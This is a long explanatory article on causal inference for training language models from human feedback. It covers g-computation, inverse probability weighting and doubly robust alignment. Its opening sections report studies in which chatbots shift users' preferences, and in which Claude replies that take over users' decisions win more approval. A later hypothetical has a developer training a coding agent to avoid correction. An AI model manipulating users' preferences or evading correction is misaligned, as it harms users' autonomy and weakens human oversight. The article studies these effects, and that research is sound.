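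In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet after the month, people who had used the friendlier versions expressed a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points, but showed no measurable gain in emotional or social health. In a parallel study, a single conversation made no significant difference to that wish a month later.

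A developer who collected ratings on the first day would overestimate how much people go on liking a friendly chatbot, but after a month the chatbot would already have changed what those people wanted. The researchers set the friendliness themselves, so the trial doesn't show that training on feedback would produce it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to find conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, making value judgements for them, or taking over decisions that depended on their values. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. But among more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Elsewhere in the data, some users regretted sending personal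 messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

A reward model trained on those ratings might well favour the risky replies. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Risky conversations became more common in the feedback data during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users or in who gave feedback.

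None of these studies followed real users through the whole loop, in which their changed preferences train the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that such loops entrench people's existing beliefs, and reports real-world evidence of one. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse the loop mathematically. In each round, users choose among several outputs, and the ones that best match their preferences w are more likely to win. The developer trains the next model on the winners. Users' preferences then move part of the way towards the features m of the new model's average output:

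new w = (1 − β)w + βm

The number β sets how quickly users' preferences move. If the developer trains only on the winners, an output with a large enough head start crowds out all the others, and users come to want exactly that output. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". It can happen to any output whose features differ from the rest. Whichever output wins, users' satisfaction reaches its maximum, so their ratings can't show whether a different winner would have been better for them.

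Mixing enough outside data into every round prevents lock-in and leads to the same result from any starting point. But whoever selects the outside data influences what users come to like. Wei and colleagues also assume that people's tastes move towards whatever the model produces. Kirk and colleagues' findings partly contradict this, since participants found the friendlier chatbots less engaging over time.

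### Influence that people want

Good teachers sometimes change what their pupils value. Suppose the AI gives piano lessons instead of showing conspiracy theories, and Bob is a child who hates practising until he can play. The scores could still be −100 and +100, but many people would now approve of the influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that the mathematics alone may not distinguish such cases, and names education and therapy as areas where influencing people may be the AI's main purpose. Its cautious proposal, ParetoUD, would forbid the piano lessons as well as the conspiracy theories, because the child who hates practising would rather have no lessons.

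People sometimes ask others to influence their later choices. In another of the paper's examples, Alice wants to eat better and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or fail at the job she gave it. The paper doesn't offer a general rule for choosing between the two, but notes that people often help each other acceptably without one.

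People could similarly disagree about why replies that take decisions away from users get higher ratings. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reveal a weakness in training on short-term preferences, but allow that they could also reflect a robust human desire to defer.

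## Why does ordinary adjustment fail when decisions come in sequence, and what does g-computation do instead?

Retraining creates feedback between one version of a model and the next. Feedback can also occur within a single case, when an early intervention changes the condition that someone checks before choosing the next intervention. The usual ways of adjusting for confounders work when there is only one decision, but with this feedback they give wrong answers, even if the log contains every confounder.

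### One decision

*Standardisation* estimates the average outcome if everyone received intervention a:

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x] · P(X = x)

Standardisation takes the average outcome for each kind of case that received treatment a, and weights it by how common that kind is in the whole population. In the family of twenty waiting for hearts, 40% are non-critical and 60% are critical. With a transplant, a quarter of the non-critical patients and two-thirds of the critical ones died, so the standardised death rate is 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 50%. Without a transplant, the death rate in each group was the same, so the standardised rate is also 50%.

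For the made-up Airbnb listings, half of which are cheap, standardisation gives a booking rate of 35% with or without the word "affordable".

### Standardising over contexts in language model training

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies standardisation to DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers. It uses two public datasets. In Anthropic's dataset, some annotators had to look for helpful replies and others for harmless ones, and the assigned task influenced both the prompts they wrote and the replies they preferred. The other dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit answers from 18 forums, and votes determine which answer in each pair is preferred. The forum influences the questions, the answers and the votes.

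Le and colleagues treat the task or forum as the confounder u. They want the preference that would result if the pair of answers had no connection to the context:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = Σᵤ P(y preferred to y′ | x, u) · P(u)

Causal DPO adds the name of a context to the prompt, computes the usual DPO loss, and averages this loss over several contexts. It uses both tasks as contexts for Anthropic's data and draws four of the 18 forums for Reddit.

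Three small language models ranked about 64% of held-out Reddit pairs correctly when trained with Causal DPO, compared with 59–61% when trained with ordinary DPO. On Anthropic's data, the scores were 58–63% with Causal DPO and 57–60% with ordinary DPO. A larger language model then judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the datasets. Causal DPO won more often than ordinary DPO in five of six comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and less often in the sixth. With a different judge, its lead on the Reddit data grew to 8 and 14 points for the two models tested.

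These results are weak evidence that the method removes confounding. The held-out pairs share the training pairs' confounding, so removing it might well lower the score. The test sets also seem small, because every ranking score in the paper is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

The published algorithm has a more basic problem. The formula requires an estimate of how people in each forum would judge a pair, but the algorithm draws forum labels without regard to where the pair came from. An answer that won in AskAcademia still counts as the winner when the prompt is labeled AskAnthropology, so the labels contain no information about preferences. A model that fitted the training data as well as possible would ignore them and learn the same confounded preferences as ordinary DPO. The gains may come from something else, such as the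 extra variety in the prompts.

Using each pair's own label would fix this, but positivity would still be a problem. The paper gives the example of a request for instructions on hacking a phone, which comes from the harmlessness task. Annotators looking for helpful replies would rarely have written it, so the data provide little evidence of how they would have judged the answers. A developer may not want their judgement on that request anyway.

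### When the first treatment changes the reason for the second

Standardisation weights each kind of case by how common it is, which stops making sense if an earlier intervention changes those proportions. *Treatment-confounder feedback* occurs when an earlier intervention changes a variable that then influences a later intervention.

The problem first came up in studies of factory workers. Disabled people tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure to chemicals at work, and they are also more likely to die early. Long exposure is therefore most common among people who stayed healthy, so a dangerous chemical can look safe. Epidemiologists call this the *healthy worker survivor effect*. If the chemical itself disables workers, correcting for this effect by comparing only people with the same employment status hides some of the deaths the chemical causes.

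James Robins, a doctor who had co-founded an occupational health clinic, published a solution in 1986 in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) reports that lawyers and officials in workers' compensation cases regularly asked him whether chemicals had probably caused a worker's illness or death. He took biostatistics classes to learn how to answer, but found that the field largely excluded the question. He also showed that the standard method of the time could find an effect of exposure where none existed, whether or not the analyst adjusted for the changing risk factors.

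### Two treatments that do nothing

Hernán and Robins illustrate the error with an imaginary trial of 32,000 people with HIV. A coin toss decides who gets treatment in the first month (A₀). Doctors then measure each person's CD4 count, a marker of immune health, as high (L₁ = 0) or low (L₁ = 1). A second random draw gives further treatment (A₁) to 40% of the people with high counts and 80% of those with low counts. The outcome Y is a health score at the end of the trial, where higher is better.

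| First treatment (A₀) | CD4 count (L₁) | Second treatment (A₁) | People | Average health (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | No | 2,400 | 84 |
| No | High | Yes | 1,600 | 84 |
| No | Low | No | 2,400 | 52 |
| No | Low | Yes | 9,600 | 52 |
| Yes | High | No | 4,800 | 76 |
| Yes | High | Yes | 3,200 | 76 |
| Yes | Low | No | 1,600 | 44 |
| Yes | Low | Yes | 6,400 | 44 |

Neither treatment affects the health score. Each pair of rows shows that the second treatment makes no difference among people with the same first treatment and the same count. The first treatment was assigned by coin toss, so we can simply compare the average scores, which are 60 for both the 16,000 people who got it and the 16,000 who didn't.

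Suppose an analyst wants to compare treating people both times with never treating them. The 9,600 people who got both treatments have an average score of 54.7, and the 4,800 who got neither have an average of 68. Treatment appears to lower the score by 13.3 points. This is ordinary confounding, because people with low counts were more likely to get the second treatment.

Comparing people with the same count does not remove the bias. Among those with high counts, the averages are 76 with both treatments and 84 with neither. Among those with low counts, they are 44 and 52. The treatment still appears to lower the average by 8 points in each group, so any weighted average of the two differences is also −8, while the correct answer is 0.

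### Why comparing like with like fails

The first treatment raises some people's counts, so two people with the same count may not be alike. The following hidden types of patient would produce exactly the numbers in the trial:

| Immune system | Share | Count without first treatment | Count with first treatment | Final health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 25% | High | High | 84 |
| Middling | 25% | Low | High | 68 |
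| Weak | 50% | Low | Low | 44 |

Without the first treatment, everyone with a high count has a strong immune system. The treatment moves the middling patients from the low-count group to the high-count group, where they make up half the patients and lower average final health from 84 to 76. Only weak patients remain in the low-count group, so its average falls from 52 to 44. The treatment has lowered the average in both groups without changing anybody's final health.

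Ignoring the count therefore leaves the estimated effect of the second treatment confounded, while holding it fixed introduces *selection bias* into the estimate for the first. If the treatment had improved health by raising the count, holding the count fixed would also have hidden that benefit.

Regression and matching have the same weakness, since they too compare people with the same count. The equation

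Y = 84 − 8A₀ − 32L₁

reproduces all eight averages in the trial. A neural network given the same inputs would learn the same pattern, and would be right to use it for prediction. The mistake is to read the −8 as the effect of the first treatment.

### The g-formula for two decisions

Robins's solution, the *g-formula*, allows the distribution of counts to depend on the first treatment. For a plan that sets the two treatments to a₀ and a₁, it is

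E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σₗ E[Y | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁] · P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀)

Without the first treatment, 25% of people have high counts and 75% have low ones. With it, the split is 50–50. The two plans come out as follows:

Never treat: 84 × 0.25 + 52 × 0.75 = 60

Always treat: 76 × 0.50 + 44 × 0.50 = 60

Ordinary standardisation would have applied the whole trial's split, 37.5% high and 62.5% low, to both plans. That gives 64 for never treating and 56 for always treating, the same 8-point error as before.

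The g-formula follows from applying the assumptions once at each decision:

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀]  (the first treatment was a coin toss)

= Σₗ E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l] · P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀)  (splitting the group by count)

= Σₗ E[Y(a₀, a₁) | A₀ = a₀, L₁ = l, A₁ = a₁] · P(L₁ = l | A₀ = a₀)  (the second treatment was random given the count)

Consistency then lets the analyst replace Y(a₀, a₁) with the recorded Y. The analyst never compares people who had different first treatments but the same count.

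### A coding agent that a reviewer corrects twice

The same numbers could come from 32,000 programming tasks. In a randomly chosen half of them, a reviewer corrects the agent's plan at the start (A₀). Halfway through, the tests are either passing (L₁ = 0) or failing (L₁ = 1). The reviewer then corrects the code in 40% of the tasks with passing tests and 80% of those with failing tests (A₁). Y is the quality of the finished program.

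Suppose, unlike in the HIV trial, that every late correction really does help and adds 5 points. The developer would then see these results:

| Method | Both corrections | No corrections | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the averages | 59.7 | 68 | −8.3 |
| Compare tasks with passing tests | 81 | 84 | −3 |
| Compare tasks with failing tests | 49 | 52 | −3 |
| G-formula | 65 | 60 | +5 |

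In the first three comparisons, corrections appear to make the programs worse. A developer who believed this might tell the reviewer to stop, or train the agent to avoid being corrected.

The log also makes the agent's performance alone look better than it is. Uncorrected tasks average 68, but the agent would average 60 if nobody corrected any tasks. The gap arises because the reviewer left tasks alone more often when they were going well. Of the uncorrected tasks, 50% had failing tests halfway through, whereas 75% of all tasks would have had them without the early correction.

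### Longer sequences

A bar over a letter stands for a whole history, so ā is the sequence of interventions a₀, a₁, …, a_K and l̄ is the sequence of conditions l₀, l₁, …, l_K. Each condition lₖ comes just before the decision aₖ. The g-formula is now

E[Y(ā)] = Σ E[Y | Ā = ā, L̄ = l̄] · ∏ₖ P(lₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ₋₁)

The sum runs over every possible history of conditions, and the product runs over steps 0 to K. Each factor is the probability of the next condition, given everything that has happened so far under the plan.

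In the log, the probability of a history also includes a factor for each treatment decision, P(aₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ), which represents the logging policy. The g-formula drops these factors because the plan fixes the decisions. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that the computer scientist Judea Pearl later called the result the "truncated factorization". Putting the factors back and summing over the decisions as well gives the average outcome under the logging policy, which is the average in the data.

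The formula gives the right answer only if exchangeability holds at every step. This is *sequential exchangeability*:

Y(ā) ⊥ Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁ = āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ  for every k from 0 to K

Among cases that have followed the plan so far and have the same recorded history, the next decision must be independent of the outcome the plan would produce. The HIV trial guarantees this by drawing each treatment at random with known probabilities. In the coding example, this condition would fail if the reviewer noticed a bad design that the log didn't mention and corrected the code for that reason.

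The history must include earlier interventions as well as conditions. If reviewers are reluctant to correct the same task twice, for example, an analyst with a missing or unreliable record of early corrections could find an effect of late corrections where none exists.

Positivity must also hold at every step. For each history that can arise under the plan, some cases in the log with that history must have received the plan's next intervention.

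Sometimes we can use a log to estimate the outcomes of fixed treatment plans but not of plans that respond to the patient. Hernán and Robins give the example of an unrecorded clinic visit that influences both the first treatment and the measured CD4 count. If the measured count doesn't itself affect health, we can still estimate what would happen if everyone got treatment both times. We can't estimate what would happen if doctors gave the second treatment only to people with low counts, because that depends on how many people would have low counts under the plan, and the unrecorded visit confounds the estimate of that number.

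### Simulating cases forward

Nobody can evaluate the sum directly for a long sequence. Even a single yes-or-no condition has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories over 100 steps, far more than any log could contain. *G-computation* estimates the sum by simulation. *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments*, a set of course notes from UC Davis, gives the steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the full history of conditions and interventions.
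2. For each step, fit a model of the next condition given the history so far.
3. Simulate a large number of cases. At each step, draw the condition from the fitted model and set the intervention to whatever the plan requires.
4. Use the outcome model to predict each simulated case's outcome.
5. Average the predictions.

To compare plans, the analyst repeats the last three steps for each one. A plan can also be a rule such as "treat once the count is low", and the simulated count then determines the simulated treatment. Finding the best such rule is a separate problem. To get confidence intervals, the analyst usually draws many new samples from the original records and repeats the whole procedure on each.

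Reinforcement learning developers do much the same when they learn a model of an environment and test a policy inside it. Waymo's replays of takeovers also simulated a different course of action, but only for a few seconds at a time from a recorded starting point.

One version of g-computation starts from the last decision and works backwards, so the analyst doesn't have to simulate or model how every condition develops. In the HIV trial, an analyst evaluating "never treat" would first predict each person's health from the count, assuming no second treatment. The prediction is 84 for a high count and 52 for a low one. Averaging these predictions over everyone who didn't get the first treatment gives 60. With more decisions, the analyst fits a new regression to the previous predictions at each step, and each regression still has to be right.

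### How errors build up

Each simulated condition becomes an input to the next step, so a slightly wrong model can produce increasingly unrealistic histories. McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021), in *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, measured the resulting bias with simulated data where treatment had no effect. They created 250 datasets of 10,000 people each and compared monthly doses of 150 mg and 50 mg. The average outcome was 500 under either plan, with a standard deviation of about 100.

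An unrecorded characteristic influenced both the outcome and a yes-or-no condition measured at each step, and doctors chose doses partly on the basis of that condition. The analysts had all the data they needed for sequential exchangeability. What they didn't know was the correct form of the models, so McGrath and colleagues tried three ways of describing a person's past conditions:

| How the models used past conditions | Bias, K = 1 | Bias, K = 5 | Bias, K = 10 | 95% intervals containing the truth, K = 10 |
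|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall average | 18.2 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 0% |
| Recent values separately, average of the rest | 0.6 | 19.6 | 34.4 | 7% |
| Every value separately | 0.6 | −5.5 | −13.5 | 73% |

The second approach looks almost perfect at K = 1, but at K = 10 it estimates an effect of about a third of a standard deviation when the true effect is zero. Testing it only on short sequences would miss this error. The most detailed models did much better, but they also became less accurate as the sequence grew longer. In parallel simulations with a yes-or-no treatment, the second approach had a bias of 15.1 at K = 10, compared with −1.1 for the most detailed models.

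One partial check is to simulate the *natural course*, in which cases receive interventions as they did in the log, and compare the simulated average with the real one. A mismatch means something is wrong with the models, but a match is less informative because the plan of interest may lead to histories that are rare in the log.

Machine learning doesn't reliably solve the problem either. McGrath and colleagues point to evidence that flexible methods can do worse than simple ones when an analyst just plugs the predictions into the formula. Flexible methods can help in estimators that also model how people chose the interventions.

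### The g-null paradox

Some of this bias is unavoidable with standard models. In *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs* (1997), Robins and Larry Wasserman showed that when there is treatment-confounder feedback, common models cannot represent a treatment that has no effect, a problem called the *g-null paradox*.

Their example has two treatments and one yes-or-no condition between them. The analyst uses a linear model for the outcome and a logistic model for the condition:

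E[Y | a₀, l₁, a₁] = θ₀ + θ₁l₁ + θ₂a₁ + θ₃a₀

P(L₁ = 1 | a₀) = σ(β₀ + β₁a₀)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Putting both models into the g-formula gives

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = θ₀ + θ₂a₁ + θ₃a₀ + θ₁σ(β₀ + β₁a₀)

If treatment has no effect, this expression must be the same for every a₀ and a₁. That requires θ₂ = 0, and it requires changes in the last two terms to cancel as a₀ varies. But θ₃a₀ is a straight line and θ₁σ(β₀ + β₁a₀) is an S-shaped curve, so their changes can cancel at every dose only if both are flat. The curve is flat only if θ₁ = 0, meaning the condition doesn't help predict the outcome, or β₁ = 0, meaning the first treatment doesn't affect the condition. Feedback of the kind in the HIV trial rules out both possibilities, so with enough data the analyst is certain to find an effect that doesn't exist.

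The paradox does not arise in the original HIV trial because each treatment is either given or withheld, and the direct effect (a line) and the effect through counts (a curve) can cancel at two points. The first treatment contributes −8 directly. It also lowers the share of people with low counts by 25 percentage points, which contributes −32 × −0.25 = +8. But for other first doses, the same fitted models would predict 59.7 at half the standard dose and 56.8 at triple the dose, instead of 60.

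Adding terms to the models reduces the error, but removing it requires a separate parameter for every possible history, which is impractical for doses that can take any value. McGrath and colleagues also show that if the second treatment works and the first doesn't, the same models will still wrongly indicate an effect of the first.

Opinions differ on how much this bias matters. Hernán and Robins observe that analysts using g-computation do sometimes find no effect, presumably because the bias is small compared with random variation. That is less reassuring for logs with millions of records, where random variation is tiny. Simulations by McGrath and colleagues show that the bias can also be large in fairly simple settings.

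The paradox led Robins to develop other methods. *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernán and Brumback, 2000) describes one that reweights the records instead of simulating new ones. This method also gives 60 for both plans in the HIV trial.

An analyst who only wants to know whether the interventions had any effect does not need to model the conditions. If sequential exchangeability holds and no intervention affects anyone's outcome, each decision should be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same history up to that point. Robins's *g-null test* checks this one decision at a time. In the HIV trial, it compares 60 with 60 for the first treatment, then 84 with 84, 52 with 52, 76 with 76 and 44 with 44 for the second.

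## What does inverse probability weighting offer, and what does it cost?

G-computation simulates what would happen to cases under a plan. *Inverse probability weighting* instead uses the real outcomes of cases that happened to follow the plan, and gives more weight to cases that were less likely to follow it.

With a single decision, the weight is one over the propensity. In the family of twenty waiting for hearts, non-critical patients had a 50% chance of a transplant, so each one who got a transplant counts as two people. Critical patients had a 75% chance, so each one who got a transplant counts as four-thirds of a person. The four non-critical transplant patients now stand for eight people and the nine critical ones for twelve, matching the whole family. One non-critical and six critical transplant patients died, so the weighted deaths are 1 × 2 + 6 × 4/3 = 10 out of 20, or 50%, the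 same result as standardisation.

### Weights for a sequence of decisions

A case follows a longer plan only if it gets the planned intervention every time, so the propensities multiply:

W = 1 / ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ)

The people in the imaginary HIV trial who never got treatment have the weights below. In each product, the first number is the chance of missing the first treatment and the second is the chance of then missing the second:

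| CD4 count | People | Chance of no treatment | Weight | Weighted number | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 3.33 | 8,000 | 84 |
| Low | 2,400 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 24,000 | 52 |

The weighted average is (8,000 × 84 + 24,000 × 52) / 32,000 = 60, which agrees with g-computation. The unweighted average was 68.

The two methods agree because weighting divides out the same decision factors that the g-formula drops:

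E[1(Ā = ā) · W · Y] = Σ E[Y | ā, l̄] · ∏ P(lₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ₋₁) · ∏ P(aₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ) / ∏ P(aₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ)

= Σ E[Y | ā, l̄] · ∏ P(lₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ₋₁)

Here 1(Ā = ā) is 1 for cases that followed the plan and 0 for all others.

Weighting everyone in the trial this way produces what epidemiologists call a *pseudo-population*. It has 128,000 members, 32,000 for each of the four combinations of treatments. Among those who missed the first treatment and had high counts, 8,000 got the second treatment and 8,000 didn't. Among those who missed it and had low counts, 24,000 got the second treatment and 24,000 didn't. The second treatment no longer depends on the count, as if a fair coin had decided it.

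Weighting removes the count's influence on treatment, but the first treatment still affects the count, as it did in the trial.

Slides from the University of Calgary describe this as a form of *importance sampling*, a general technique for using samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. Reinforcement learning researchers usually use that name. If the new policy also chooses at random, the 1 in the numerator is replaced by the new policy's probability of choosing the logged action.

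### Marginal structural models

Twenty yes-or-no treatments make more than a million possible plans, and no log is likely to have enough cases of each. Robins and colleagues therefore proposed *marginal structural models*, which describe the average potential outcome of every plan with a few parameters. According to the University of Oxford's *Marginal structural models*, such a model is structural because the effect it represents should persist when someone intervenes, and marginal because it leaves out some or all of the variables other than treatment.

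For the coding agent that a reviewer could correct twice, a simple model is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = β₀ + β₁a₀ + β₂a₁

An analyst can fit the model by ordinary regression on the weighted records. This gives β₀ = 60, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 5, so early corrections have no effect and late ones add 5 points. The analyst uses the test results from halfway through to calculate the weights and doesn't include them in the equation.

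This avoids the g-null paradox. If corrections had no effect, β₁ and β₂ would both be zero, and the model allows that however strongly corrections influence the tests. The analyst needs a model of how the reviewer decides, but not of how programs develop. If an algorithm made the decisions and logged its probabilities, even that model is unnecessary. The equation can still be wrong, for example if it includes only the number of corrections but their timing also matters.

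Analysts usually fit these models with *stabilised weights*:

SW = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁) / ∏ₖ P(Aₖ | Āₖ₋₁, L̄ₖ)

The numerator is the probability of the same treatments given only the earlier treatments. In the HIV trial, 30% of people who missed the first treatment also missed the second. The never-treated people therefore have weights of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 if their counts were high and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 if they were low. Their average is still 60, but their weights now add up to 4,800, the actual number of never-treated people, instead of 32,000. Across the trial, the weights range from 0.5 to 2 instead of from 2.5 to 10.

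Stabilising the weights helps when a model pools many plans, because a few people on rare plans would otherwise dominate the fit. It doesn't improve the estimate for a single fixed plan, because everyone who followed that plan has the same numerator in their weight.

An early application estimated the effect of zidovudine, an HIV drug, on mortality. In the raw data, people taking it died at 3.6 times the rate of people who weren't. Adjusting for their CD4 counts and other characteristics at the start lowered the ratio to 2.3. A marginal structural model that also accounted for later changes in CD4 count gave a ratio of 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.0, suggesting that the drug probably saved lives.

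### How quickly the data run out

Suppose a developer wants to evaluate a fixed plan of 20 decisions for an agent, and the logged agent had a 50% chance of making each decision as the plan requires. About one record in a million follows the whole plan, since 0.5²⁰ = 1/1,048,576. The weighted estimate is unbiased, but in a log of ten million tasks it uses only about ten records, each with a weight of about a million.

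The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. It is 3,840 for the 4,800 never-treated people in the HIV trial, a modest loss, but only ten for the ten million records in the agent's log.

The policies don't have to differ much for this to happen. Suppose the logged agent chose between two options with equal probability, and a new agent would choose them 60% and 40% of the time. Each decision multiplies a record's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 20 decisions, the effective sample size is about 46% of the log, and after 100 it is 2%. After 500, it is about three records in a billion. A language model makes a choice for every *token*, a word or part of a word, so one long answer can involve 500 decisions. Two similar models will nearly agree on most of them, though.

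A high effective sample size can also be misleading. The records with the largest weights are the rarest, so a log may by chance contain none of them. The remaining weights are then more even, which keeps the effective sample size high.

A cleverer estimator cannot remove the basic problem. Kato, Yasui and McAlinn (2021), in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, give the lower bound on variance that the usual estimators can reach in large samples with one decision. If the new policy always takes action a, the part of the bound that comes from noisy outcomes is the average of

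Var(Y(a) | X) / P(A = a | X)

An action that the old policy took 1% of the time therefore contributes 100 times as much noise as one it always took.

### Accepting some bias

The most common remedy is *clipping*, which caps the weights at some maximum. Here is what it does to the estimate for never treating people in the HIV trial, dividing by the sum of the weights:

| Maximum weight | Estimated health | Effective sample size |
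|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3,840 |
| 5 | 64.8 | 4,615 |
| 3.33 | 68 | 4,800 |

The cap reduces the weight of untreated people with low counts, who are already underrepresented in the log. As the cap tightens, the estimate for treating no one moves back towards the confounded average of 68. With a cap of 5, the estimate for treating everyone twice stays at 60, because none of those weights exceeds 5. Two treatments that do nothing then appear to lower health by 4.8 points. With 32,000 people, the cap plainly does more harm than good, but with 50 it might not.

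Another remedy is to use fewer factors in each weight. If rewards arrive along the way, an analyst can weight each reward using only the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions can't affect it. This adds no bias, but it doesn't help when the only outcome comes at the end, such as whether a finished program works.

A cruder version uses only the probability of the current decision. Suppose a program works only if an agent chooses correctly at both of two steps, and the logged agent chose correctly half the time at each. An agent that always chooses correctly would always succeed. But weighting by the second decision alone gives a success rate of 50%, which is the rate for an agent that takes over at the second step, because half the records with a correct second choice had a wrong first one. PPO, a common algorithm for training language models, also uses a separate ratio for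 each token, and it clips those ratios. The error stays small while the new model stays close to the one that wrote the answers.

Estimating the propensities can help even when they are known. Suppose coin tosses decide which of 100 people get a treatment, and 60 get it. Weights based on the true probability of 50% make the treated group count as 120 people and the untreated group as 80, while weights based on the observed 60% and 40% make each group count as 100. Kato and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulated experiments in which an algorithm kept changing its probabilities as results came in. Their estimator often did better with estimated probabilities than a comparable one did with the true ones. They think this is because the true probabilities sometimes came close to zero and made the weights unstable, but note that the usual theory doesn't explain it.

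### A second model as insurance

Weighting fails if the propensity model is wrong, and predicting outcomes directly fails if the outcome model is wrong. A *doubly robust estimator* combines them so that either one can be wrong. For a single decision, let m(a, X) be the predicted outcome of intervention a and e(a | X) the estimated propensity. The estimate is the average, over all cases, of

m(a, X) + 1(A = a) / e(a | X) · (Y − m(a, X))

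The first term predicts everyone's outcome under a. The second is a correction based on the weighted prediction errors for the cases that actually received a.

To see why one correct model is enough, take cases with the same X. Let μ be their true average outcome under a and p their true propensity. If exchangeability holds, the estimate for them averages

m + (p / e) · (μ − m)

so its error is

(m − μ) · (1 − p / e)

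The first bracket is zero if the outcome model is right (m = μ), and the second is zero if the propensity model is right (e = p).

When both models are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so the combined error is usually small. Suppose 30% of a group would die if untreated, and half the group goes untreated. An outcome model predicts 20%, and a propensity model puts the chance of going untreated at 40%. Weighting alone gives 37.5%, the outcome model alone gives 20%, and the doubly robust estimate is 32.5%.

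Doubly robust estimation protects against only some errors. If the propensity model had given 10% instead of 40%, the doubly robust estimate would be 70%, much worse than the outcome model's estimate alone. The method also doesn't protect against an unrecorded confounder, because both models can then fit the log perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen under a different treatment.

### Which texts people read

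Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, brought these methods to language model training, and describe their work as the first to do so. They start with texts that have a numerical response attached, such as a rating. The propensity is the probability that a reader was shown a particular text. They want the average response if random people read texts written by a new model f:

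V(f) = average of [P_f(X) / P_R(X)] · Y

P_f(X) is the probability that the new model writes text X, and P_R(X) is the probability that the experiment assigned it. Crowdworkers usually get texts at random, so there is no confounding to remove. The weights correct for the difference between the texts the new model would write and the ones people rated.

Their doubly robust version adds an outcome model, which can be trained on ordinary logs, even confounded ones. If the experiment's assignment probabilities are correct, the correction term removes the bias from the logs. In principle, a small experiment can therefore make a large, biased log safe to use.

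The team trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on two datasets and had GPT-4 compare pairs of its texts. The first dataset contained social media comments that people had labelled as hateful or not. GPT-4 judged the doubly robust model's text less hateful than text from a model trained with the outcome model alone in 56% of 2,000 comparisons. The second contained short arguments for supporting the Hong Kong protesters, with ratings of how far readers thought the United States should support them. On this dataset, weighting alone beat the outcome model alone in 54% of comparisons, but the doubly robust version beat weighting alone in only 44%. The ratings were hard to predict, so the outcome model probably added more noise than it removed.

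To test for confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every rating used to train the outcome model. For the method that relied on that model alone, the version with correct ratings beat the reversed version in 55% of comparisons. For the doubly robust method, the reversed version won 54% of the time. The theory doesn't predict this result, and Lin and colleagues don't explain it.

These differences are small, and people hardly agreed on the task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human judges of the Hong Kong texts scored 0.17 with one another and 0.22 with GPT-4. The experiments also used a language model's estimates instead of the known assignment probabilities. This worked better in practice, but it means the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

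### Which answers annotators compared

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the usual training data, in which an annotator chooses between two answers to a prompt. The propensity here is the probability that the *reference model*, which wrote the answers, would produce a given answer. A developer may not know this probability, for instance when several models wrote the answers.

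The outcome model predicts which of two answers people will prefer. The method uses it to predict how often a new model's answers would beat the reference model's. It then corrects this prediction with the annotators' real choices, weighted by how much more likely the new model is than the reference model to write those answers.

Xu and colleagues derive limits on how far each training method can fall short of the best possible model. The limit grows with the error in the reward model for PPO, with the error in the estimated reference model for DPO, and with the product of the two errors for their own method. If each error is 0.1, the product is 0.01.

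They tested the estimator on artificial data about film reviews, in which the new model's answers truly beat those of the reference model 68.1% of the time. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with an untuned one, or both. When at least one of the two models was correct, the estimates became accurate as the data grew. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely fell beyond 800 records.

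In training, the results varied by task. For summaries of Reddit posts, where the reference model was known to be somewhat wrong, GPT-4o preferred the new method's summaries to those of seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. For dialogue, the version with the Bradley–Terry formula beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO.

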